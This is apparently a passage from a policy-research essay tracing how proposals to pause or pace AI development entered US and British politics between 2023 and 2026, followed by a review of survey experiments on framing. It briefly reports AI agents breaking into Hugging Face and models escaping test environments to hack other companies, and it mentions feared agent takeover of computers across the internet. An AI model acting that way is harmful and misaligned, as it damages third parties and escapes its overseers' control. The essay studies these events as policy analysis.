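Politicians' own behavior is harder to interpret. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that likely Democratic candidates for president avoided taking a position on Sanders's proposal, and some party strategists feared this would leave them unprepared. The candidates had certainly heard of a pause by then. A candidate who had studied the idea and thought it harmful could have said so, but a candidate might also have kept quiet because they were undecided or didn't want to offend voters or donors.

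## What reached the policy debate between 2023 and 2026

American senators publicly discussed a pause in AI development within two months of the first famous call for one. Two of them dismissed the idea, arguing that a pause would not happen rather than that it would do harm.

### The 2023 letter and the senators' answer

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Elon Musk, who set up his own AI company that year. No leading company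 agreed to the pause.

On May 16 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter. Altman said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 and had no plans to start within six months. But he thought the letter framed the problem wrongly, and asked for safety standards, audits and an agency to license powerful models. Senator Cory Booker told Marcus that "nobody's pausing," because no institution existed that could enforce a pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that scientists elsewhere would not stop and that America's adversaries were moving ahead.

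Booker's claim was political and Blumenthal's was strategic, but neither was about the benefits or drawbacks of a six-month pause. Booker's is a strange reason for a senator to give, since Congress could have created an enforcement body, at least for American companies. Blumenthal's is a good objection to a pause by the United States alone, but the signatories had asked for one that covered everybody.

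Marcus's reply to Booker probably hurt the case for a pause more than either senator did. Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic and explained that he had signed the letter to draw attention to how serious the problems were. Because he would not defend the pause as practical, the senators had no worked-out proposal to weigh.

Policymakers did consider strict rules that year if the rules worked through testing, licensing or reporting. In July Amodei testified to the same subcommittee and asked for testing and auditing of new models. In September Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license the developers of advanced AI. President Biden's executive order in October required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, a threshold that could also have served as a cap. Little came of these efforts, since the licensing plan never became law and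 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI moratorium that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but would not have paused AI development.

### Britain's change of course

The British government published its plans for AI a week after the pause letter. The plans, which it called "pro-innovation", left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. Seven months later, the government hosted an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park.

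Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the change to the power of ideas. In this account, people who framed generative AI as a threat to humanity led British policymakers to see its arrival as a crisis, and the policymakers changed their approach in response. Cheung treats the ability to set the agenda on digital technology as a distinct kind of power. Other motives probably contributed, since Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI.

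At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. The summit produced no agreement to slow development, and Sunak had said beforehand that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

The pause letter's warning reached a major government within months, but its proposal for a pause did not. This counts against the view that industry talk kept the whole subject out of politics. One possible explanation is Kingdon's finding that problems and proposals reach the agenda separately, and that politicians who accept a problem attach whatever proposal is ready. Government testing was a small step because companies already tested their own models, but nobody had a comparable plan for a pause.

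In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories ranged from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The proposal was narrower than the 2023 pause because it would have left most AI development alone, but it had no end date. No government had adopted it by the end of the year.

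### Insiders ask for the option to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable, and some of his employees disagreed. In March Carlsmith listed three things that safety depends on: progress in safety research, the ability to judge how dangerous a system is, and the capacity to restrain AI development. In June Anthropic itself said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development.

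Its chief executive, Amodei, asked Congress for milder measures that month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared advanced AI to airplanes and called for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would check each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei acknowledged that AI might soon look more like nuclear material than like airplanes, which would call for tougher measures, but wrote that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

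The essay also contains a rare written admission that safety advocates limited their requests to what they thought policymakers would accept. Amodei says that he and other advocates had spent several years asking for modest things, such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data on jobs. "These are not enough," he writes, "but they have felt like all that was possible." He recalls that most policymakers saw AI as a fairly ordinary technology and could not be persuaded that it needed more than a hands-off approach.

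Amodei's admission shows that a prominent expert shaped his proposals around what he thought politicians would accept. The only thing he left out may have been mandatory testing. He doesn't say that he was holding back a call for a pause, and he later wrote that a pause made little sense in those years. He says he also kept his requests modest because laws written before anyone knew what the dangers would look like might have missed them.

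Congress was working on even milder measures. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from early June by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On July 23, Trahan, Obernolte and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk.

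Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. In 2023 he had told senators that a pause was the wrong way to frame the problem, but three years later his company temporarily stopped training on its own while the race continued.

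On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control the speed of automated AI research. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day and later 1,386, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, and the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

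The signatories agreed that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Blumenthal had cited that pressure as a reason to forget about a pause, but they used it to argue for building the means for a joint one. People who share the same belief about rivals can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they think governments can change the conditions of competition.

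Some signatories' personal comments follow the logic of an assurance game, in which each side holds back only if it expects the others to. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone, so everyone had to slow down together. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that this would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

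### From "untenable" to "we must slow the pace"

The demand soon spread beyond the companies. A letter dated September 4 on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all the leading laboratories to agree on a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. The letter appealed to the companies because AI was moving so fast, but it did not treat the framework as a substitute for government action. A few days later, an Anthropic employee resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives".

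In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported support from two of Amodei's main rivals the same day. Parekh also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, as a dissenter.

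This was eight months after Amodei had called stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable. He gave two reasons for acting now:

- **Faster progress.** AI's growing role in AI research had sped up progress, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems if nobody checked it.
- **The Hugging Face attack.** Amodei thought that a group of agents with the same motives and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over computers across the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

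Neither reason is about whether rivals would stop. China had as much to gain from AI in September as in January, and Amodei still wrote of coordinating with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". Faster progress may even make racing more tempting, because a leading company can use its better AI to extend its lead.

The danger can still affect what is feasible. In Grace's two-player game, a higher chance of disaster turns an arms race into an assurance game. The attack raised people's estimates of the danger, and the July statement showed each company that the others were worried too. Amodei does not make this argument, but he does say a coordinated slowdown would let companies work on safety without giving up their commercial advantage or America's lead.

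He also hadn't dropped the January claim altogether.

| 2026 | What Amodei ruled out | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| January | Stopping AI, or slowing it substantially | Chip export controls, and a "slight moderation" in speed with the time they would buy |
| June | Tougher measures than testing, for the time being | Mandatory testing and a power to block dangerous models |
| September | Nothing new, but he said that pacing does not mean halting | Outside evaluators inside companies, then limits on speed in democracies, then global coordination |
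| November | Stopping or pausing, which he called "infeasible and undesirable" | Speed limits in law |

In January Amodei had already described some slowing as a possible benefit of chip export controls, if they held China back. By September he was saying that the industry had to slow down. He also promised that progress "will still seem fast", so the amount of slowing he wanted may not have grown much. But he no longer claimed that AI progress couldn't be slowed, only that it couldn't be stopped.

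Amodei calls a pause infeasible, but his company has adopted two partial ones, and the law he proposes in his November essay could impose others on his competitors. As Parekh describes it, the essay's fifth principle for legislation is a set of capability thresholds. A company that reached one would have to pause training and deployment of more capable models until its safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to at least January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better defenses against misuse.

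He may be reserving the word "pause" for a general halt to the whole industry, which would make his position consistent. But the word seems to affect what people are willing to discuss. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco in favor of pacing, but says a pause "was always a fraught idea". Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing means. A vague word can help get an idea onto the agenda, because people who want different things can all support it, but legislators eventually have to choose one of those things.

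Critics on both sides of the safety debate doubt how far Amodei has moved. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wants a full stop and finds it absurd that Anthropic will voluntarily wait only 14 days before letting a new model help improve the next. Häggström calculates that if the company is six model generations away from losing control, these waits will delay disaster by 84 days (6 × 14). On the same assumption, the legally required wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would delay it by roughly a year or more, but Anthropic will not adopt that wait alone. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down, and thinks the industry should not set its own pace.

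The company's lobbying also gives some reason for doubt. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could prevent stronger rules later. Amodei had said in September that the industry must slow down, but a month later his company was asking Congress for a bill that safety advocates thought would leave the law weaker. Anthropic may have expected Congress to reject anything stronger, but business interests, which Hashim suspects, would also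 explain the request.

### What Washington did with the idea

President Trump answered the September essay within days. The Associated Press reported on September 14 that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Unlike the senators who dismissed restraint in 2023, he denied the danger itself, so he had no need to argue that a slowdown was impossible.

Two weeks later the White House nevertheless reached an agreement with AI companies, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, companies signed the accord's voluntary commitments with Trump on September 29. Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to the first part of his plan, which involved outside evaluators. In early December the White House gave companies until the end of the month to hire external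 auditors. Auditing does not limit the pace of development, though auditors could later help check whether companies were keeping to a limit.

Safety groups did not ask the Senate for a slowdown either, nor for a pause or a cap. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a joint letter to Senate leaders on September 16, four days after Amodei's essay. The groups wrote that advanced AI posed catastrophic and plausibly existential risks, and demanded, at a minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws.

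One of the groups was the Future of Life Institute, which had organized both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. The institute may have left out restraint because it expected senators to reject the idea. Another possible reason is that the coalition also included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, and a list of minimum demands contains only what every member can accept. Senators who read this letter would not have learned from it that some of its signatories wanted AI development to stop.

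Restraint did not enter a major bill until early December. The main federal proposals changed quickly over the second half of the year:

| When | Proposal | Main requirements | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | FRONTIER Act, first version | Transparency, independent audits, incident reporting | A uniform national standard |
| September | Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care for AI companies, and a power to block unsafe models | Federal law would override them |
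| By December | FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Stronger laws stay |
| December | MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Stronger laws stay |
| December | SAFE AI Act, draft | Government safety standards, evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on capability growth | Stronger laws stay |

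Stan (2026) describes the September draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Hashim and colleagues describe the December versions and call the change on state laws "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as the first bill to deal directly with pacing and with AI that improves itself. The bill would let the federal testing office limit the growth of capabilities and require companies to maintain a set level of human oversight. They think these powers would in effect let the office ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Anthropic reported in June that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months. If that rate continues,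 the length will grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

The sponsors did little to advertise this part of the bill. They released an outline on November 19 with a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs, a Democrat, spoke of guardrails, penalties and emergency powers. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said companies should "show they've done their homework". Don Beyer, a Democrat, hoped for "responsible AI innovation". None of them mentioned slowing AI down. They may have seen the limits on growth as a technical detail, or they may have thought that talk of a slowdown would lose the bill Republican votes.

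Bills that would openly restrain AI have attracted less support. Senator Sanders, who called for an immediate pause in September, also has a restraint bill with Representative Greg Casar. Hashim and colleagues do not count it among the "three serious frontier AI bills on the table". That is the judgment of three journalists, but it fits Kingdon's account of how specialists narrow a long list of proposals to the few they consider seriously.

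By November, legislators who wanted a slowdown could draw on a more specific proposal than any the senators had in 2023. Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15 percent of each company's computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They doubt that a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable.

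*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports dozens of AI bills in both chambers of Congress by mid-September, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. These figures show that AI bills normally move slowly through Congress, so the fact that a pause did not reach a vote is weak evidence that anyone suppressed it.

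The evidence consists of individual statements, which do not show how often restraint came up. To measure that, a researcher would have to go through each year's hearing transcripts and policy documents, record every mention of a pause, cap or slowdown, and note who dismissed it and why. Without such a count, someone looking for dismissals can find a few whether or not they were common.

### What each account would have predicted

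Each of the three accounts implies a prediction about who would put restraint on the agenda, when, and which options would still be missing afterwards. These predictions are weaker evidence than real forecasts because they were made after the events, when it is easy to fit them to the facts.

If inevitability claims kept restraint out of the debate, it should have entered when influential people stopped making those claims, and any option they still called impossible should have stayed out. If competition was the obstacle instead, companies should have called for restraint once they saw a way to bind or inspect their rivals, and only one-sided proposals should have stayed out. If people had rejected slowing down on its merits, they should have changed their minds when AI became more dangerous or extra time became more useful, and options with large drawbacks and small benefits should have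 stayed out.

| Account | Right about who? | Right about when? | Right about what stayed out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Real competition | Yes | Mostly no | Partly |
| Rejection on the merits | Yes for Amodei, doubtful for officials | Yes | Unclear |

The "who" column does little to distinguish the three accounts. Company leaders and their staff brought slowing down into the debate in 2026, and all three accounts can explain this, because these people had called slowing down impossible, had rivals to worry about, and, in Amodei's case, had thought it pointless.

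Timing is more useful for telling the two accounts apart. No new way of inspecting rivals appeared between January and September, and the July signatories said that the tools for a joint slowdown did not yet exist. If the competition account were right, calls for a slowdown should have come only after those tools existed. Amodei instead cited danger, as the merits account predicts. The competition account does explain why the July signatories asked for tools first, and why Anthropic will accept a 14-day wait on its own but wants a law before it accepts a 60-day one.

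The timing of events in Congress partly supports the exclusion explanation. Outsiders had been asking for a pause since March 2023, but none of the leading bills included a restraint option. Twelve weeks after the heads of the main AI companies backed a slowdown, limits on capability growth appeared in one. But the Hugging Face attack came shortly before, and could have had the same effect without the endorsements. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act cite both. Jacobs mentioned models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and Beyer mentioned "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts".

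None of the three leading bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, includes a pause that would take effect only if other countries joined. Competition is no reason to leave out such a pause, because nobody would have to stop alone. The omission therefore favors the exclusion account, under which people who think any pause is impossible do not distinguish a joint pause from a unilateral one. But legislators would also omit a joint pause if they thought it would do more harm than good, and they have not published their reasons, so we cannot tell which explanation is correct.

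The accounts also fit different people. Amodei's behavior since 2023 is mostly consistent with rejecting a pause on its merits, with competition as a second reason that has limited how far he will go. Booker and Blumenthal argued only that a pause was infeasible, though they may also have had a considered view of its downsides.

### Applying the four-part test

From 2023 to 2025, a general pause easily met the first two conditions for saying that something kept a policy out of debate. Two large public appeals and extensive polling show that people wanted a pause. Specialists knew of the idea, since many of them had signed the appeals.

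The evidence for the third condition, an observable step that kept the option out before any open decision, is mixed. The strongest evidence is an exchange at a May 2023 hearing, when two senators dismissed a pause as infeasible and a supporter agreed with one of them. Amodei's admission about what "felt like all that was possible" also helps, though it may not have been about a pause. A deleted clause or a refused hearing would be stronger evidence than either. The senators spoke in public, and anyone who disagreed could have answered them. A signatory of the letter also spoke at the hearing, so the pause had a better chance than clean air did in Gary.

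The fourth condition requires a similar case in which that step was missing and the outcome was different. Licensing is a possible example. It is open to much the same objection as a pause, that foreign developers would carry on regardless, but Blumenthal backed it four months after he dismissed a pause. So a belief that rivals will not stop does not always keep a strict rule off the agenda. But licensing also had Altman's support and would have cost companies less than a pause, and either could explain its better reception.

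The Hugging Face attack and the change in what company leaders were saying came within weeks of each other, so comparing 2026 with earlier years cannot easily separate their effects. It would help to find politicians who took up a slowdown after the attack but before those leaders endorsed one. The New York letter came eight days before Amodei's essay, but more than a month after he signed the July statement. It also called for an agreement among companies and proposed no law, so it is a poor match for East Chicago, which passed an ordinance while Gary was still avoiding the subject.

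## What survey experiments show about inevitability and framing

Unlike the political record of 2026, a survey experiment could separate the effect of the Hugging Face attack from the effect of what company leaders were saying, because the researcher decides what people read.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, then ask everyone the same questions and compare the groups' answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, politics and everything else, so a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the message. A framing effect is a change in people's opinions caused by which aspect of an issue a message stresses.

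Suppose one group reads that AI is advancing quickly, and 52 percent of them support a pause. Another group reads the same text plus a sentence saying that nobody can stop this progress, and 45 percent support a pause. The extra sentence lowered support by 7 points. If the second text had also mentioned China, nobody could tell which addition lowered support.

There seems to be no published experiment that tests how people react to claims that AI progress is inevitable. The closest evidence comes from psychologists who studied how people react to election results, fees and traffic laws that look certain, and from experiments that varied what people read about AI's timing, effects or inner workings.

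### Liking what seems likely

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each person first read one of five forecasts from a supposed group of experts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

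Republicans liked Bush less when he seemed likely to lose, and disliked Gore less when he seemed likely to win. Democrats responded similarly to their own candidate, Gore, and showed a weaker tendency to view Bush more favorably when he seemed likely to win (p = .07). Ratings from people without a party did not shift. The effect was modest; the test statistics imply that the forecast explained about 4 percent of the variation in Bush's ratings that party did not explain.

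An election forecast also indicates what other voters think, so the partisans may have been conforming to majority opinion. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees put the chance of a tuition change at 20, 50 or 80 percent. The change was either an increase or a cut, and either very large or small. The more likely a large change seemed, the more favorably students viewed it, whether it was an increase or a cut. Likelihood did not affect their views of small changes. Students still much preferred cuts to increases.

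If people react to AI in the same way, someone who becomes convinced that it is coming will see more good in it, and so less reason to stop it. This would be the kind of influence Lukes described, where a grievance never forms. But Kay and colleagues asked people only how they felt about an outcome and gave them no chance to prevent it, and a student could feel calmer about a tuition increase and still sign a petition against it.

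### When people push back

Psychologists have also found the opposite reaction, called reactance, in which people value a freedom more when they are about to lose it. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that people's reaction depends on whether the loss is certain.

In one experiment, 76 students read that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the students who read nothing more, those told the law was certain viewed lower limits more favorably (a standardized coefficient of 0.26, where 0 means no relationship), and those told it was only probable viewed them less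 favorably (−0.18, p = .06). Among students who drove a lot, the coefficients were 0.41 and −0.40.

In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving. For half of them the ban was in the United States, and for the other half it was in India, where it would not affect them. People said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them when an American ban was certain, and more when officials might still vote it down. It made no detectable difference whether the chance of defeat was "quite small" or "reasonable".

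These results suggest that saying "AI will almost certainly keep advancing" might increase opposition, while saying "nobody can stop AI" might reduce it. But that is hard to reconcile with the tuition study, where students became more accepting as the odds of an increase rose to 80 percent, well short of certainty. Perhaps the reactions differed because a phone ban takes away something people do, while a tuition increase only costs them money, and AI progress could resemble either one.

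There are other reasons to be cautious. The phone experiment had only about 32 people in each of its eight groups. *Turning Restriction Into Change*, with roughly 110 participants, found that neither of two mandatory versions of an environmental initiative produced significantly more reactance than a voluntary one. That sample was also small, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

A large replication has also cast doubt on some of the theory behind this research. Kay and colleagues drew partly on cognitive dissonance, the idea that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. In a classic test, people write an essay against their own views, and the theory predicts that those who feel they chose to write it will change their minds more. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) repeated the test with 4,898 people in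 39 laboratories and did not find the predicted effect. *When Replication Fails*, by Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, discusses several possible explanations. The test concerns how people justify their own actions, whereas nobody in the tuition study had chosen the tuition, so the failed replication weakens the background theory more than the tuition study's result.

Field evidence suggests that living with a change reconciles people to it more than expecting it does. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three studies of real changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's presidency. In each case, people rationalized the change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before, although they had known it was coming. By analogy, using chatbots every day may have reconciled more people to AI than any forecast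 has.

### Experiments about AI

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people's views change with how soon they expect AI to arrive. In March 2024 they divided 2,440 American adults into four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups each read a different date by which experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no date. Everyone then said how worried they were about losing their job and whether they supported policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

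The forecast dates barely changed people's views on policy. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about jobs, perhaps because it seemed the most believable. Menon and Zhang concluded that warnings of imminent change may not mobilize the public. Their results also give no sign that such forecasts weaken support for limits on AI.

This is only weak evidence about inevitability claims, because the messages were about when AI would arrive, not whether anyone could prevent it. Most people may also have already expected AI to arrive, in which case reading that it would arrive would change little. With about 610 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more.

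A larger experiment did find effects on policy views. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by an imaginary politician, while a control group read no statement. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to stay at the cutting edge. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two.

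In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Battiston and colleagues also offered people three real petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign, while the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced it by 3 points or slightly more. About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign at least one petition, but only about 3 percent did. Evidently, people can become more supportive of government action without becoming more willing to act on that support. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

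Each statement combined a prediction about jobs with a promise about policy, so none of them isolates inevitability. But participants also had to write down two arguments for or against intervention, and these may contain relevant evidence that nobody has extracted. A language model sorted the arguments into eight categories, including job losses, security risks and mistrust of politicians. No category covered the argument that AI can't be stopped, so the model put any instances of it under other headings. Rereading the answers of the 3,304 people in the control group would show how often the public offers this argument unprompted.

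The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that designs messages for advocates, has come closest to testing a way to reduce fatalism. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, conducted between July 2022 and March 2023. Two of the messages tested explained that people choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results. These messages lowered agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 and 6 percent compared with a control group.

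FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for advocates, recommends distinguishing AI from human intelligence because this "reduces fatalism and fear". The support for this claim comes from interviews and focus groups, in which people who had talked about AI taking over seemed reassured to read that it has no consciousness. The survey experiments did not measure fatalism. They asked how confident people were that society, the government or companies could reduce bias in AI, but the published results do not include any effects on those answers.

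This message may not suit campaigners for an AI pause, because it makes AI seem controllable partly by making it seem less dangerous. The FrameWorks Institute recommends it for correcting the idea that AI is "an intelligent being that poses an existential threat". Someone who accepts the message may conclude that people could stop AI but don't need to.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented policies with randomly varied features. People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their preferences for government over company control, and for international over national rules, were only about a quarter as strong. People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety,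 but by a smaller margin. Officials and their advisers mostly belong to that group, so polls of the general public may overstate how strongly the people who set the agenda favor safety over innovation.

*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is an experiment registered at Cornell University in June 2026, with 1,500 planned participants. Some would watch a video on how technology replaces workers, some on how it makes them more productive, and the rest on an unrelated economics topic. The outcomes include an index of support for AI regulation. The trial may add evidence on framing, but it does not vary whether AI progress is presented as inevitable, and its public entry gives no results.

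The experiments differ in whether participants could express support for restraint at all:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Closest answer to a restraint option |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | The date when AI would arrive | Limits on automation |
| Battiston and colleagues | A politician's view of AI and jobs | A tax on robots, or stronger regulation of AI and social media |
| FrameWorks Institute | Explanations of AI, bias and responsibility | A halt until an independent ethical assessment, in the first two of the three experiments |
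| Lundgren and Tallberg | The aim, authority and level of a policy | Putting safety before innovation |
| Bottan and Preuss | Videos on technology and work | An index of AI regulation, whose contents are not public |

FrameWorks asked about something very similar to a pause months before the March 2023 open letter that called for one, but it did not publish a separate result for that question.

### Messages about rivals

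Pollsters have paid slightly more attention to the strategic claim that a rival will build whatever one side gives up. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) covers a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults. At first, 39 percent supported developing AI weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked respondents to suppose that another country was building such weapons, support rose to 53 percent.

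The 14-point rise is larger than any effect Battiston and colleagues found on demand for intervention. It suggests that many people accept the logic of a race once they hear it. But Gallup asked the same people both questions, so they could see what had changed and may have felt that their answer should change too. Weapons are also a special case, since a country may need them only because others have them.

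A mention of China seems to matter less for views on regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China. This shows that the risk of falling behind doesn't persuade most voters to give up on strict rules. To find out whether it persuades some of them, a pollster would have to ask a random half of respondents the same question without mentioning China.

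Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that only 43 percent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, which helps explain the result. Pew does not campaign on AI policy, so its figure is a useful check on polls by groups that do.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of an early report on American opinion, comes closest to an experiment on race messages, though it predates the debate about pauses. It includes a survey experiment on how to communicate the dangers of an arms race between the two countries, and concludes that doing so requires explaining the trade-offs between policies. This finding doesn't address whether people think anyone could stop the race.

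A joint pause by the United States and China would need support in both countries. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules on AI to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules.

### Polls that ask about a pause

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), based on American surveys from 2021 to 2023, found widespread support for slowing down advanced AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used answers from 1,099 of the people surveyed in 2023 to study whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowdowns and bans. This kind of study can show which beliefs go together, but not whether one causes another.

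The most relevant poll is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute. Seventy-five percent expected companies to develop AI as capable as human experts, and 67 percent expected superhuman AI. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe.

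If 75 percent of Americans expected expert-level AI and about 65 percent wanted a pause, at least 40 percent must have held both views (75 + 65 − 100). Expecting AI did not keep these people from wanting a pause. They may have been forecasting what would happen under current policy, rather than claiming that policy would have no effect.

Still, the breakdown by group gives some support to the view that a sense of inevitability weakens the demand for a pause.

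| Group | Expected expert-level AI | Pause among its three most popular approaches? |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot about what AI can do | 86% | No |
| Knows little about what AI can do | 59% | Yes |
| Household income above $100,000 | 82% | No |
| Household income below $50,000 | 67% | Yes |
| College graduates | 80% | No |
| No college degree | 72% | Yes |

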